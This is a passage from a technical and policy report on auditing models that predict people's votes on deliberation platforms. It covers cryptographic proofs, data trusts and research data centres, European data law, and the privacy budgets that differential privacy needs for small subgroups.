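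Modern systems replace the coin tosses with a single short proof that anyone can check. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) used such proofs to audit a model on 32,768 real US mortgage applications, measuring how much its approval rate differed between groups. They split the applications into 32 batches and produced a proof for each in under four seconds, or about two minutes in total. The proven gap was within 0.0029 of the gap across all their held-out data.

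They also proved the model's calibration error. This is closer to an audit of predicted votes, because calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the real outcomes. Each of the 32 batches took about 14.7 seconds, for a total of just under eight minutes. At that rate, 3,000 held-out responses would take about 45 seconds.

Those times apply to one type of model and took considerable engineering to achieve. A simpler design failed beyond a few thousand applications because the sums became too large, and another was too slow to set up. The team also found that a placeholder code in the mortgage data had distorted both the proofs and the fairness figure until they dealt with it. Polis's automatic "agree" votes could cause a similar problem, and a proof of the resulting error rate would still pass without revealing it.

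The operator must know the question to produce the proof, so this method doesn't hide the auditor's tests from the operator. An operator could also choose favourable rows. Uddin and colleagues use a published random string to select rows, but their proofs don't yet show that a bank used the string as required. They consider zero-knowledge proofs slower and harder to build than enclaves, but see an advantage in not having to trust a chip maker. That advantage looks more valuable after the hardware attacks of 2025 and 2026, at least for models small enough for these proofs to be practical.

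Cryptographic proofs are harder to apply to language models. In *zkLLMPoT*, a 2026 design, the operator publishes a commitment to the model's parameters and proves that the committed model gets a certain score on a set of test texts. The parameters stay secret but the test texts are public, so an auditor could not use this design unchanged with participants' private answers.

A held-out test also requires evidence that the model never trained on the hidden votes. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving what it outputs, because training takes far more computation and often involves randomness. The auditor doesn't need a proof of training if the predictions are committed before participants answer new questions, because the model can't have trained on answers that didn't exist yet.

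### The totals can still reveal a vote

Enclaves, multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs provide input privacy, but none of them limits what people can learn from the agreed totals. Suppose an audit finds 21 errors in a subgroup of 60. One participant then withdraws, and a repeat audit finds 20 errors among the remaining 59. Even if both audits have a valid attestation or proof, anyone who knows who left can tell that the model was wrong about that person, and can work out the person's vote if they also have the prediction.

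An encrypted list of tests makes it easier for a dishonest auditor to single out one participant deliberately. The auditor could request tests on two groups that differ only by that participant, and both groups would pass a minimum size of 20. The operator would notice this in an ordinary remote query but can't read the encrypted list.

A proof can reveal less than a full count, for example only that the error rate is below 40 percent. But each further threshold narrows the range of possible values, and Uddin and colleagues have not yet worked out how much a series of such answers reveals. The parties therefore have to build output privacy into the program, by having it reject groups that overlap too closely or add noise to the counts before releasing them.

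## Who should hold the responses and decide which auditors get access?

Even with remote queries, enclaves or cryptographic proofs, somebody has to store the responses, choose the auditors and approve the figures they publish. The operator, the public body that commissioned the consultation, a research data centre or a data trust could do all of this, or several organisations could share the tasks. For most consultations, it is probably best for an existing research data centre to store the responses and for a small independent board with a duty to participants to decide who can use them.

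### Four possible holders

| Holder | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Already has the records and knows their quirks | Chooses who checks its own work |
| Commissioning public body | Can write auditors' access into the operator's contract | May want the consultation to look sound, and participants may be criticising it |
| Research data centre | Has secure computers, trained staff and no stake in the result | Serves mainly academic projects and owes participants no special loyalty |
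| Data trust | Trustees must put participants' interests first | Few exist, and each needs money and competent trustees |

Leaving the responses with the operator takes the least work, because nobody has to copy or move them. But the operator can then refuse an auditor access as easily as it can veto a remote query. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, point out that regulated auditors in finance have a legal right to information, and that auditors of AI have no equivalent right.

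A public body can solve this problem by contract, but participants may trust it less than the operator. If a council keeps the votes on its traffic plan, a shopkeeper who needs a council licence may not want council staff to see their vote against the plan. The council may also hope that an audit finds nothing wrong, since a bad result would weaken the case for its plan. In a workplace study, the client is the employer, which should not hold identifiable answers.

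A research data centre has no such interest. Its staff protect data and support research, but nobody there is responsible for asking whether participants would want a particular audit. The trustees of a data trust have that responsibility.

### What a data trust requires

In a legal trust, trustees hold something for the benefit of other people. Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), proposed that people pool their legal rights over their data, such as the rights to see, move or erase them, and appoint trustees to exercise those rights. The data can stay where they are because the trustees hold only the rights. A trust could also set the rules while another organisation ran the computers, much like the board and data centre suggested above.

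Trustees owe participants undivided loyalty, which is stricter than an ordinary duty to take reasonable care. They can accept a fee, but they can't otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with participants'. If a participant sues, the trustees have to show they acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence argue that a company that collects data can't meet this standard because it also has to serve its shareholders, so an operator that called itself a data trust would not qualify.

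The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit, defines a data trust more loosely, as any legal arrangement in which someone independent looks after data. Under this definition, trustees have to make decisions that fit the trust's purpose. If that purpose were to improve local services, they might release votes that participants would rather keep private. A trust for deliberation data should therefore state in its founding document that participants' privacy comes before any other purpose.

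People could join a trust when they sign up for a deliberation platform. Delacroix and Lawrence envisage many trusts with different attitudes to risk, so that people can choose one and switch later. They also consider publicly funded default trusts for people who make no choice, with frequent reminders and an easy way to leave. But a consultation that lasts 11 days, the median in Gelauff's Polis sample, is hardly long enough to support several trusts, and an auditor would have to negotiate with each one. Most participants could therefore realistically choose only whether to join a single trust.

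Letting participants withdraw is harder to arrange. The trustees can ask the operator to erase a person's responses, but European law lets researchers refuse if erasure would seriously impair their work. No one can remove a vote from totals that are already public. The trust should process withdrawals in batches so that nobody can work out one person's vote by comparing audits. It should also tell participants the deadline for withdrawing from each audit.

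Participants also need a way to remove bad trustees. Delacroix and Lawrence rely on the courts to enforce a trust. English courts can also replace a trustee, but a lawsuit would be too slow and expensive for most participants. Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, suggest a more practical structure for patients' records, a charity whose voting members include people other than its trustees. The Charity Commission's model constitution for this kind of charity lets members vote a trustee out at a general meeting. However, the trustees must further the charity's purposes for the public benefit, which is another reason to write participants' privacy into those purposes.

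### Why few data trusts operate

The ODI ran three pilots between December 2018 and March 2019, funded by the UK government, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich, London. In the London pilot, for example, it considered how to combine commercially sensitive data on charging points for electric cars. The ODI found strong demand for data trusts and concluded that existing legal structures could support them. But the pilots only studied whether a trust could work, and the ODI called for funding to take projects such as the wildlife pilot further.

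Later projects have also produced more designs than working trusts. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (Aapti Institute and Open Data Institute, 2021) surveyed 45 practitioners and found that existing projects performed many of a trust's functions but struggled to perform all of them. Some successful projects were not trusts, such as Driver's Seat, a cooperative through which drivers pooled data about their work. The Data Trusts Initiative chose its first pilots in 2022. They included a trust for the fishing town of Brixham and another for a study of children born in Scotland, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023).

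A third pilot in that group, by Redhead and colleagues, began after more than a million people in England opted out, within a month, of a plan to share family doctors' records. The team surveyed 184 patients and 86 doctors, interviewed 18 people and held two focus groups to find out what kind of data trust patients would accept. It did not try to set one up.

A smaller project, the Choral Data Trust Experiment, did put shared control into practice. An intermediary collected choirs' preferences about how AI developers could use their recordings and turned them into rules for the dataset. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (2024) describes the experiment as still under way and raises the question of how the approach would work with many more contributors. Thousands of people who each spent 15 minutes on a website would be much harder to consult than a few choirs.

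Money has been a persistent problem. In March 2026 a data trust for statistics on the use of open-access books announced that it would close by the end of April. Six publishers and library services had successfully exchanged data through its system. But its campaign to raise 1.7 million euros had brought in only 10,000 in five months, according to *OAEBUDT Partner Update* (Drummond, 2026). In *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship*, a review for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Field Reid and Modhvadia (2024) report that people across the field described shortages of funding and staff. The review also found too little evaluation to say whether such projects deliver what they promise.

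Data trusts also face legal obstacles. Delacroix and Lawrence note that Europeans can appoint a nonprofit to bring complaints about their data, but that trustees would need new legislation to exercise people's rights to access, move or erase data. The EU's later Data Governance Act describes these rights as personal and says people cannot waive them. *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of data governance by disability communities, still reports substantial legal and practical challenges for data trusts.

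None of these trusts was designed to let auditors examine political opinions, and a consultation may not need a full trust. Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts* suggests that trusts may be most valuable when data has many suppliers, many possible uses and disagreement about which uses to allow. A consultation has many participants but perhaps only one audit. A board could take on the trustees' duty of loyalty by contract. This would give participants much of the same protection at a lower cost, although a court would have less power to intervene for them.

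### How a research data centre vets an audit

Research data centres already give outsiders controlled access to tax, health and census records. In the UK many of them follow a framework called the Five Safes, which DARE UK (2024), a programme to connect the country's secure research facilities, used in designing a national network. The framework divides the decision about access into five parts. For an audit of predicted votes, they might look like this:

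| Part | What the centre checks |
|---|---|
| Safe people | The auditor has had training, has declared who is paying, and has signed a promise not to identify anyone |
| Safe projects | The audit serves the public and needs these particular records |
| Safe settings | The auditor works on the centre's computers and can't copy records out |
| Safe data | The centre has removed names, exact voting times and other details the audit doesn't need |
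| Safe outputs | Staff examine every table before the auditor can take it away |

An auditor working this way can usually look at individual rows, unlike someone who sends remote queries. They could notice that half of a group had copied their answers from the same leaflet, or that authors' automatic "agree" votes were distorting the error rate. They could also recognise a neighbour, even without names, so the centre relies on training, supervision and the threat of losing access.

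The centre's definition of a safe person may be too narrow for this purpose. If it accepts only university researchers, it excludes the journalists and campaign groups who have most reason to doubt the operator. It should judge whether applicants can handle the data safely, and let them work with an approved researcher if they can't. Staff also shouldn't reject a project because its findings might embarrass the operator.

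### What a minimum of ten hides

Centres often refuse to release figures about very few people. The minimum group size varies. If it is ten and an auditor finds that a model mispredicted the votes of seven of the eight participants over 80, the auditor can't report any figure for that group.

The centre may have to hide other figures too. If the published total is 600 errors among 3,000 participants, and the other age groups add up to 593 errors among 2,992, anyone can subtract to find the missing result. The centre then has to leave out a second group or round the totals.

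Many centres apply the minimum to every count in a table, so it also affects groups much larger than ten. In the earlier example about banning cars from Main Street, the 20 votes from people aged 65 and over were divided into counts of 6, 8, 2 and 4. All four are below ten, so the whole table would be blank even though the group is twice the minimum size. To publish an error rate of 20 percent, the auditor would need at least 50 people, which would give ten wrong predictions. For an error rate of 5 percent, the auditor would need 200.

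Withholding a count can still reveal information about it. If the centre withholds the number of errors in a group of 60 because it is below ten, readers who know the rule can infer that the error rate is at most 15 percent. The centre could publish the 21 errors in the earlier subgroup of 60, because there were also 39 correct predictions and both counts are at least ten.

The usual remedy is to merge small groups, but this can hide the error the auditor found. Suppose the eight people over 80 are grouped with 22 people in their seventies, for whom the model made four errors. The table would then show an error rate of 37 percent (11 of 30 people), instead of 88 percent for the older group and 18 percent for the younger one. An auditor who searched across combinations of ten attributes could publish almost none of the results without merging groups.

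If a group is too small for the auditor to publish its result, the auditor can still report it confidentially to the operator's engineers. The operator already has these eight people's votes, so the report would reveal nothing new about their opinions unless the audit had collected new answers that only the data centre holds. But the public would have to trust the operator to fix the problem. The centre could also let the auditor publish that the model performed badly for at least one group too small to report, without naming the group.

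### Open figures and restricted records

A custodian can offer several levels of access, with stricter checks for more revealing data. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides a close example. The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions, then turned each transcript into a digital twin, or agent. The agents matched their originals' answers to a large US social survey 69 percent of the time, while the participants gave the same answers two weeks later 81 percent of the time.

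Each agent works from a whole interview, so someone free to ask it anything might draw out private details. The team therefore planned two levels of access. Anyone can see the agents' combined answers to a fixed set of tasks, but researchers must pass a review to get individual answers to their own questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) adds that every agent has a log of its uses, visible to the person it represents, and that participants can withdraw their consent.

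A deliberation platform could adapt this by publishing approval and error rates for large groups, letting approved auditors run programs remotely, and showing individual rows only to auditors in a secure research environment. Zaccour and colleagues recommend a similar combination, and insist that published statistics should supplement, not replace, auditors' access to individual records. The log is also worth copying, because participants could see who had used their responses and complain. The Stanford arrangement is weak for auditing in one respect, because the team that built the agents also set the terms of access. A platform would need somebody independent to set those terms.

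### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of personal data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law also protects data that reveal sensitive information indirectly, so a predicted vote linked to a participant probably counts. In 2025 the court held that whether data with names replaced by codes are personal for a recipient depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify anyone. A few known votes can single out a participant's row in a vote matrix, so auditors should assume that the matrix is personal data even without names.

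Three of the exceptions in Article 9 are most relevant to an audit:

| Exception | Condition | Consequence for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | A specific, freely given "yes" that the participant can withdraw | Any auditor can use it, but people who refuse drop out of the test |
| Research or statistics | An EU or national law that allows the use, with safeguards | University teams may qualify more easily than commercial auditors |
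| Substantial public interest | An EU or national law that is proportionate and protects participants | It could support compulsory audits where such a law exists |

The auditor also needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds, such as consent or a public task. The second and third exceptions usually depend on national law, so the same audit could be lawful in one EU country but not in another.

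The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, sets conditions for public bodies that choose to share protected data, such as making researchers work in a secure environment, but doesn't give auditors a right to see responses. Public bodies normally have two months to answer a request. The act also regulates businesses that act as go-betweens for data and creates a voluntary register of nonprofits that collect data for the public good, which is where a charitable custodian would fit best. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the act and moving simplified versions of its rules into another law, the Data Act. It also proposed changes to the GDPR, so anyone setting up a custodian should check the current text of these laws.

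Article 40 of the Digital Services Act comes much closer to giving researchers a right of access. They can apply to a national regulator, which can require a platform to give them non-public data. Detailed rules for this took effect in October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study what the act calls systemic risks, which include harm to public debate and elections. But the article covers only very large platforms and search engines, so on most deliberation platforms an auditor's access depends on consent, a contract or the operator's goodwill.

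### What to tell participants at sign-up

No published survey seems to have asked participants whether they would accept an audit of their political opinions. The nearest evidence concerns health records. *Community views on the secondary use of general practice data* describes four focus groups in which a moderator explained that asking every patient for permission can make very large datasets impractical and unreliable. In two groups nobody changed their mind. Everyone in the third group and most people in the fourth moved towards accepting use without individual permission. Those who moved tended to want the data to be anonymous and to be told clearly who would receive it and why.

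A deliberation platform can give that account, but it can't honestly promise anonymity. The participants in the focus groups run by Redhead and colleagues also wanted some control over their data and a way to get redress if something went wrong. A notice that meets these wishes could read:

> We use software to estimate how you would vote on statements you haven't seen. Independent auditors may compare its estimates with your real votes. They won't get your name or email address, but someone who knows some of your opinions might recognise you. We will list every audit and who carried it out. You can refuse and still take part, or withdraw before the date shown below. We can't remove your votes from results we have already published.

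The notice should also name the custodian, state how long the custodian will keep the responses, and give a contact for complaints. If auditors will ask extra questions to test the predictions, participants should know that before they start.

Asking permission can make an audit less accurate because some groups refuse more often than others. *NHS national data opt-outs* found that younger adults in England became more likely to opt out during the 2021 dispute over doctors' records. If a quarter of a 60-person subgroup refused, the sampling error in its measured error rate would rise only from about 6 to 7 percentage points. The greater danger is that people who distrust the organisers may be both more likely to refuse and harder for the model to predict. The auditor should therefore report how many people in each group refused.

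### Capture, cost and delay

A custodian can lose its independence from the operator, especially if the operator funds it. Patients in Redhead and colleagues' study worried about "a compliant board of trustees". *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk in the yearly audits that the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms, where auditors may depend financially on the companies they examine. It notes that remedies such as rotating audit firms or state-funded auditors have received little attention.

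For a deliberation platform, the commissioning body could pay the custodian a fixed sum in advance, so that neither the operator nor the council could cut its funding after a bad result. Board members could serve a single term and publish their reasons for every refusal. Some of the patients wanted a board made up mostly of people whose data it held. A consultation could choose such members by lot from its participants, though some of them would have supported the winning proposals and might not welcome an audit. The board would also need someone who understood statistics and privacy. These measures make the board harder to capture, but a determined council could still appoint experts sympathetic to it.

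The failure of the book-data trust shows how hard it can be to fund a custodian by subscription. A single town is unlikely to be able to afford one, but a national research centre could serve hundreds of consultations with the same staff and rules. Even a shared custodian may cost more than it is worth for a small poll about parking. The organisers could instead publish only the votes people cast, clearly labelled as such, without predictions.

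Delay is the most serious objection for consultations that lead to a quick decision. If the auditor applies after voting closes and the custodian takes two months to reply, the council may already have adopted its plan. But most of the work can be done before the consultation opens. The custodian can approve the auditor, test the program on mock data and agree which tables it will release, leaving the audit itself and any unexpected questions for after the vote. DARE UK found that a standard risk assessment helped data owners approve research projects faster, and it has funded software that partly automates output checking. If the auditor still can't finish in time, the council should mark any predicted figures it uses as unaudited, and the custodian should keep the records so that the audit can go ahead later.

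## How does differential privacy work, and what does it cost in a small subgroup?

A custodian that refuses to release figures about fewer than ten people can still reveal a single person's vote. Suppose an auditor asks how many car owners' votes on the car ban the model predicted wrongly, and the answer is 74 out of 212. The auditor then asks the same about car owners who live anywhere except Mill Lane, and the answer is 73 out of 211. Both groups are far above the minimum. But only one car owner from Mill Lane took part, so the model must have predicted her vote wrongly. Anyone who knows that it predicted "agree" can work out that she voted against the ban.

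Differential privacy counters this differencing attack by adding random noise to every total, with the amount based on how much one person could change that total. The noise hardly affects figures for thousands of participants, but it can swamp figures for 60.

### Why rejecting suspicious pairs is not enough

Totals can expose a vote even if the custodian turns down every request whose group is nearly the same as an earlier one. Suppose the model made one error about Ana and Ben together, one about Ben and Carla, and two about Ana and Carla. It must have been wrong about both Ana and Carla, and therefore right about Ben. Real groups are larger, which makes the equations longer, but a computer can solve them the same way.

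Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that if someone can ask for totals over any groups they like, the noise in each answer has to be at least of the order of √*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the data. With less noise, an efficient program can rebuild almost the whole database. Against an attacker with unlimited computing power, the noise has to grow in proportion to *n*. As an example of rebuilding almost the whole database, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) describe a reconstruction that gets only 0.01 percent of the entries wrong, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*.

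For 3,000 participants, √*n* is about 55, although the theorem doesn't specify the exact multiple. Answers accurate to within one or two people would therefore be unsafe if an auditor could ask enough questions. According to *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, the attacker can choose the groups at random and needs only basic linear algebra, and researchers have made the attack work on real systems. So a custodian has to limit both the accuracy and the number of its answers.

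### A limit on one person's influence

Dwork and colleagues first published their definition of differential privacy in 2006. Let *D* be the audit data and *D′* the same data with one participant's answer changed. Let *M* be a program that calculates a result and adds random noise. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

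The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At zero, the result can't depend on the data. At 0.1, no result can be more than 1.11 times as likely with a participant's real answer as with the opposite one, and at 1 the limit is 2.72 times. The limit holds even if an attacker knows how everybody else voted. It also applies to anything someone later calculates from the published result.

To meet the definition, the custodian first works out the sensitivity of a figure, which is the most that one person could change it. If each participant answers one held-out question, one person can change the number of wrong predictions by at most 1. The custodian then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its standard deviation is

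noise = √2 × sensitivity / ε

With a sensitivity of 1 and ε of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 errors and stays within three errors 95 percent of the time. If one participant's answer changes the true count by 1, the peak of the published count's probability distribution also moves by 1, and the probability of any published figure changes by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>.

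Suppose the custodian has a budget of 1 for the two requests about car owners and uses half of it on each. The noise then has a standard deviation of 2.8 in each total and 4 in the difference between them. The auditor might receive 76.1 and 71.4, which differ by 4.7, and would learn very little about the woman on Mill Lane from that difference.

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, researchers find that smokers often have lung disease, so anyone who knows that Alice smokes can infer that she is at risk, whether or not she took part in the study. In the same way, if an audit shows that nearly all shopkeepers oppose the car ban, a reader can guess the opinion of a shopkeeper who never opened the website.

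### Overlapping groups and separate groups

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls composition the most important property of differential privacy. Composition means that several private results remain private when combined, though with a weaker guarantee. According to McSherry (2009), in *Privacy Integrated Queries*, the combined privacy budget is the sum of the queries' budgets if the same people can appear in several queries, and the largest single budget if each person can appear in only one.

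Each participant is in only one age group, so an auditor can use the whole privacy budget on every row of a table of age groups. If the auditor also wants tables by sex and by district, every participant appears in all three, so each table gets a third of the budget and three times as much noise. The auditor can choose later questions after seeing earlier answers, and the privacy guarantee still holds as long as the custodian stops answering when the budget runs out.

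### Noise in the subgroup of 60

In the running example, the model was wrong about 21 of 60 people in a subgroup, or 35 percent, compared with 20 percent of all 3,000 participants. The table shows how much noise different privacy budgets add, assuming the group's size is public. Sampling error alone is 6.2 percentage points for the subgroup.

| Budget | Noise on the count of errors | Noise on the subgroup's error rate | Noise and sampling error combined | Chance of seeing 21 or more errors if the true rate is 20% |
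|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0 | 6.2 points | 0.5% |
| ε = 1, one query | 1.4 | 2.4 points | 6.6 points | 0.6% |
| ε = 0.1, one query | 14 | 24 points | 24 points | 21% |
| ε = 1, split evenly over 50 overlapping queries | 71 | 118 points | 118 points | 42% |

With a privacy budget of 1 for a single query, the 15-point gap stays visible. The noise and sampling error are independent, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and the total is barely larger than the sampling error alone. With a budget of 0.1, the noise hides the gap. About one audit in five would report at least 21 errors in a subgroup for which the model is no less accurate than for everyone else.

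In the last row, the noise is 71 errors, which is more than the 60 people in the subgroup. The published number of errors would be below zero or above 60 more than half the time. For all 3,000 participants, the same noise is only 2.4 points. A privacy budget that works well for the overall error rate can therefore make a subgroup's error rate meaningless. OpenDP's teaching slides give the rule of thumb that a dataset has to be much larger than 1/ε to be useful. In the last row, each query gets an ε of 0.02, so 1/ε is 50, nearly the size of the subgroup. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes the larger effect on small groups as a hazard that can create or amplify systemic bias.

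A looser version of the definition reduces the noise when there are many queries. It adds a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side of the formula, so the noise grows with the square root of the number of queries. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) gives a conversion formula for this version. With δ at one in 100,000, the conversion gives noise of about 34 errors for the 50 queries, instead of 71. That is still 57 points in the subgroup, far too much to see the gap.

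### One vote or a whole person

These figures assume that each participant answers one held-out question. If each answers ten, the subgroup supplies 600 answers, of which 210 contradict the predictions. The custodian must then decide whether the privacy budget applies to each answer or to all ten of a participant's answers together.

| What a budget of 1 protects | Sensitivity | Noise on the count | Noise on the error rate |
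|---|---|---|---|
| A single vote | 1 | 1.4 | 0.24 points |
| All ten votes of one participant | 10 | 14 | 2.4 points |

Protecting all of a participant's answers together multiplies the noise by ten, because one participant could change all ten comparisons. The noise on the error rate is then the same as if each participant had answered only one question. The extra questions reduce sampling error but not the effect of the noise.

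Protecting each vote separately takes less noise than protecting all of a participant's votes together, but the guarantee is much weaker. If a participant casts ten votes, a privacy budget of 1 for each vote adds up to 10 for the person. Changing all ten votes could then make a given result up to *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times more likely. Someone could infer that a participant sides with drivers by combining small hints from the votes on the car ban, the car park and the wider road, without learning any particular vote. For political opinions, the custodian should therefore protect all of a person's votes together.

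This is a problem when some people vote far more than others. If one participant has cast 2,000 votes and all of them count, the sensitivity is 2,000 and the noise would hide the result. Averaging each person's error rate solves this, because one person can then add at most 1 to the sum. The same averaging already keeps very active participants from dominating a remote query.

*Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a compromise in another data release. Its designers protected individual actions, but chose the noise so that 99 percent of users would also get a stated level of protection for all their actions together, while the most active 1 percent got less. Adding inactive users to the data would have weakened the guarantee for everyone else by pushing more of them into the top 1 percent. The same compromise on a deliberation platform would give the weakest protection to the people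 who had given the most opinions.

The same arithmetic applies to people who vote alike, so a privacy budget of 1 for one participant is a budget of 3 for a family of three. Privacy protection weakens gradually as the group grows, which also determines how small a coordinated group an auditor can hope to detect.

### Choosing the groups in advance

Under a privacy budget, each overlapping group an auditor tests makes the answers about all the others less accurate. The auditor should therefore name a few groups in advance, preferably ones that don't overlap, and give the most important group the largest share of the budget. An auditor who doesn't have to work within a privacy budget can instead test hundreds of groups and use stricter statistics afterwards to account for the number of tests.

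An auditor who still wants to search could randomly divide the participants in two, look for suspicious groups in one half and test them in the other. Nobody is in both halves, so each half has its own full privacy budget. But only about 30 of the subgroup's 60 members would be in the half used for testing. The subgroup's sampling error would rise to 8.7 points, and the noise would rise to 4.7 points even if the auditor used that half's entire budget on this one group.

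Another approach is to publish a single detailed table, for example with a cell for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes. Each person is in exactly one cell, so every cell can have the full privacy budget of 1. The auditor can then add up cells to form any group without using more of the budget. If the subgroup of 60 covers 16 cells, the noise in its total is √16 × 1.4, or 5.7 errors, which is 9.4 points. That is four times the noise for a single group named in advance, but less than a tenth of the noise for 50 separate queries.

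Publishing the exact size of cells this small could reveal who took part, so the custodian would have to hide those sizes too. Hiding them raises the noise to about 14 points. Such a search could find a subgroup in which the model is wrong about nearly everybody, but it would probably miss the 15-point gap.

Even for larger groups, the custodian has to decide whether to treat their sizes as public. The original definition compares two datasets of the same known size, as in the calculations above. The later version from Dwork and colleagues compares the data with and without one person, which also hides whether that person took part. The auditor then needs a noisy count of right predictions as well as wrong ones. With the same protection for each person's answer, the noise on the subgroup's error rate rises from 2.4 to 3.5 points. Hiding who took part is seldom worth the extra noise in a consultation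 open to a whole town, but it may be when employees answer questions about their managers.

### Who sets the budget and who spends it

In McSherry's system, the organisation that holds the data gives each analyst a privacy budget. The analyst decides how much of it to use on each query, and the software subtracts that amount and refuses any query that would exceed what is left. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar commercial service that protects each user's data as a whole and enforces a strict budget on the results that marketing analysts receive. An audit needs the same bookkeeping, but LinkedIn wants its advertisers to get useful answers, whereas a platform operator may not want its auditor to get them.

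The operator could hide errors by setting a tiny privacy budget, and the auditor always benefits from a larger one. The custodian should therefore set the total, and the auditor should decide how to divide it.

Privacy budgets add up even when they go to separate auditors. If a newspaper, an opposition party and a university each get a budget of 1, anyone who reads all three reports has results with a combined budget of 3. The custodian therefore has to divide a single total among all auditors, and the first can use up what a later one needs. This is a disadvantage compared with publishing every vote, although auditors can share the noisy figures and reanalyse them as often as they like.

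The privacy budget also covers only the results the custodian has counted against it. If the operator publishes exact approval rates for small groups alongside the noisy error rates, a reader can still subtract one approval rate from another and may learn how someone voted. If the operator has already published every vote, noise in the audit can protect only answers that are not in the public file, such as answers to the auditor's new questions.

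### Noise from the custodian or from the participant's device

In the approach described so far, the custodian holds the real answers and adds noise to the totals. OpenDP's *The Local Model* points out that participants then have to trust the custodian completely. They also depend on its security, because noise in the published results doesn't protect the stored records from hackers.

Participants' own devices could add the noise instead, using a survey method from 1965 called randomised response. The participant's phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it tosses again and sends "agree" or "disagree" according to the second toss. On average, three quarters of the answers are true, and any participant can plausibly deny that the answer sent was their real opinion. Cyffers notes that this corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. To get an ε of exactly 1, the phone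 would send the true answer 73 percent of the time.

The auditor knows how often the phones lie and can correct the total for it, but the correction leaves a lot of noise:

noise = √(*n* × *e*<sup>ε</sup>) / (*e*<sup>ε</sup> − 1)

For the subgroup of 60 with ε of 1, the noise is 7.4 errors, or 12 percentage points, about five times as much as the custodian would have added for one query. This ratio grows with the square root of the group's size, reaching 37 for all 3,000 participants.

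With device noise, the auditor can count errors in as many groups as they like once the phones have sent their answers, without weakening anyone's protection. With 50 overlapping queries, the noise in the subgroup stays at 12 points, compared with 118 when the custodian splits its privacy budget evenly across the queries. For a group of this size, device noise becomes the better choice at about six queries.

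The phones could randomise only the answer to the auditor's extra question, so that the platform's model still learns from real votes. However, randomising the answers makes it easier for fake participants to distort the audit, because one false report can count for more after the auditor corrects for the randomness.

The two kinds of budget are not directly comparable. Cyffers points out that when many devices add bell-shaped noise to numbers that a server then sums, a budget of ε for each device amounts to roughly ε/√*n* for someone who sees only the sum, where *n* is the number of devices. An operator could therefore report a far smaller budget than a rival for the same procedure, simply by assuming that everyone trusts its server.

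### Written answers

A little noise often makes a sentence useless, while a total can remain useful. To make a written answer differentially private, software has to choose words partly at random, which damages the meaning. If the software drops the condition from "I'd support the ban if there were night buses", an auditor who finds a mismatch with the prediction can't tell whether the model or the rewriting caused it.

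In *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025) asked 721 people how much rewriting they would accept. Each participant read short messages to a chatbot about a health matter and moved a slider between the original and four rewritten versions. The researchers chose versions with similarity scores of about 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, where 1 means the same as the original. They tested four methods, two that replace words or parts of words and two that generate a new text.

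People kept the original message in 59 percent of 7,210 choices, chose the mildest rewriting in another 22 percent, and chose the strongest in only 2 percent. Yet they had scored high on a questionnaire about privacy concerns. They accepted more rewriting from the methods that generate new text, which produce more natural sentences. Adding personal and medical details to the message made people choose only very slightly more privacy.

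These were imaginary messages about health, and nearly a third of the respondents lived in South Africa. People might be more careful with their own political opinions. They might also be less willing to have a machine change them, because participants in a deliberation write to persuade others.

The budgets in the study show how weak the formal protection becomes when the text stays readable.

| Method | ε for a similarity of 0.2 | ε for a similarity of 0.8 |
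|---|---|---|
| TEM, which replaces words | 1.6 | 3 |
| DP-MLM, which replaces words or parts of words | 20 | 125 |
| DP-Prompt, which paraphrases with a language model | 35 | 65 |
| DP-BART, which rewrites the whole text at once | 300 | 1,400 |

The rows are not directly comparable. TEM uses a variant of differential privacy that protects a word less the more it differs from its replacement. DP-MLM and DP-Prompt apply the budget to each small piece of text, so the total for an answer of 100 pieces is 100 times as large. DP-BART's figure covers the whole document, but with an ε of 20 the formula still allows a result to be nearly 500 million times as likely for one document as for another.

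Cyffers argues that a large ε can still protect people when there are many possible outputs. A phone that reports one of 3,790 emojis needs an ε of 9.3 to send the true one 75 percent of the time, while a phone that reports "agree" or "disagree" needs only 1.1 to send the true answer as often. The argument is weaker for a deliberation platform, because someone who wants to know a participant's opinion of the car ban often only has to distinguish two possibilities. In the emoji example, if an attacker knows that the true emoji is one of two, and the phone sends one of those, the odds are more than 11,000 to 1 that it is the true one.

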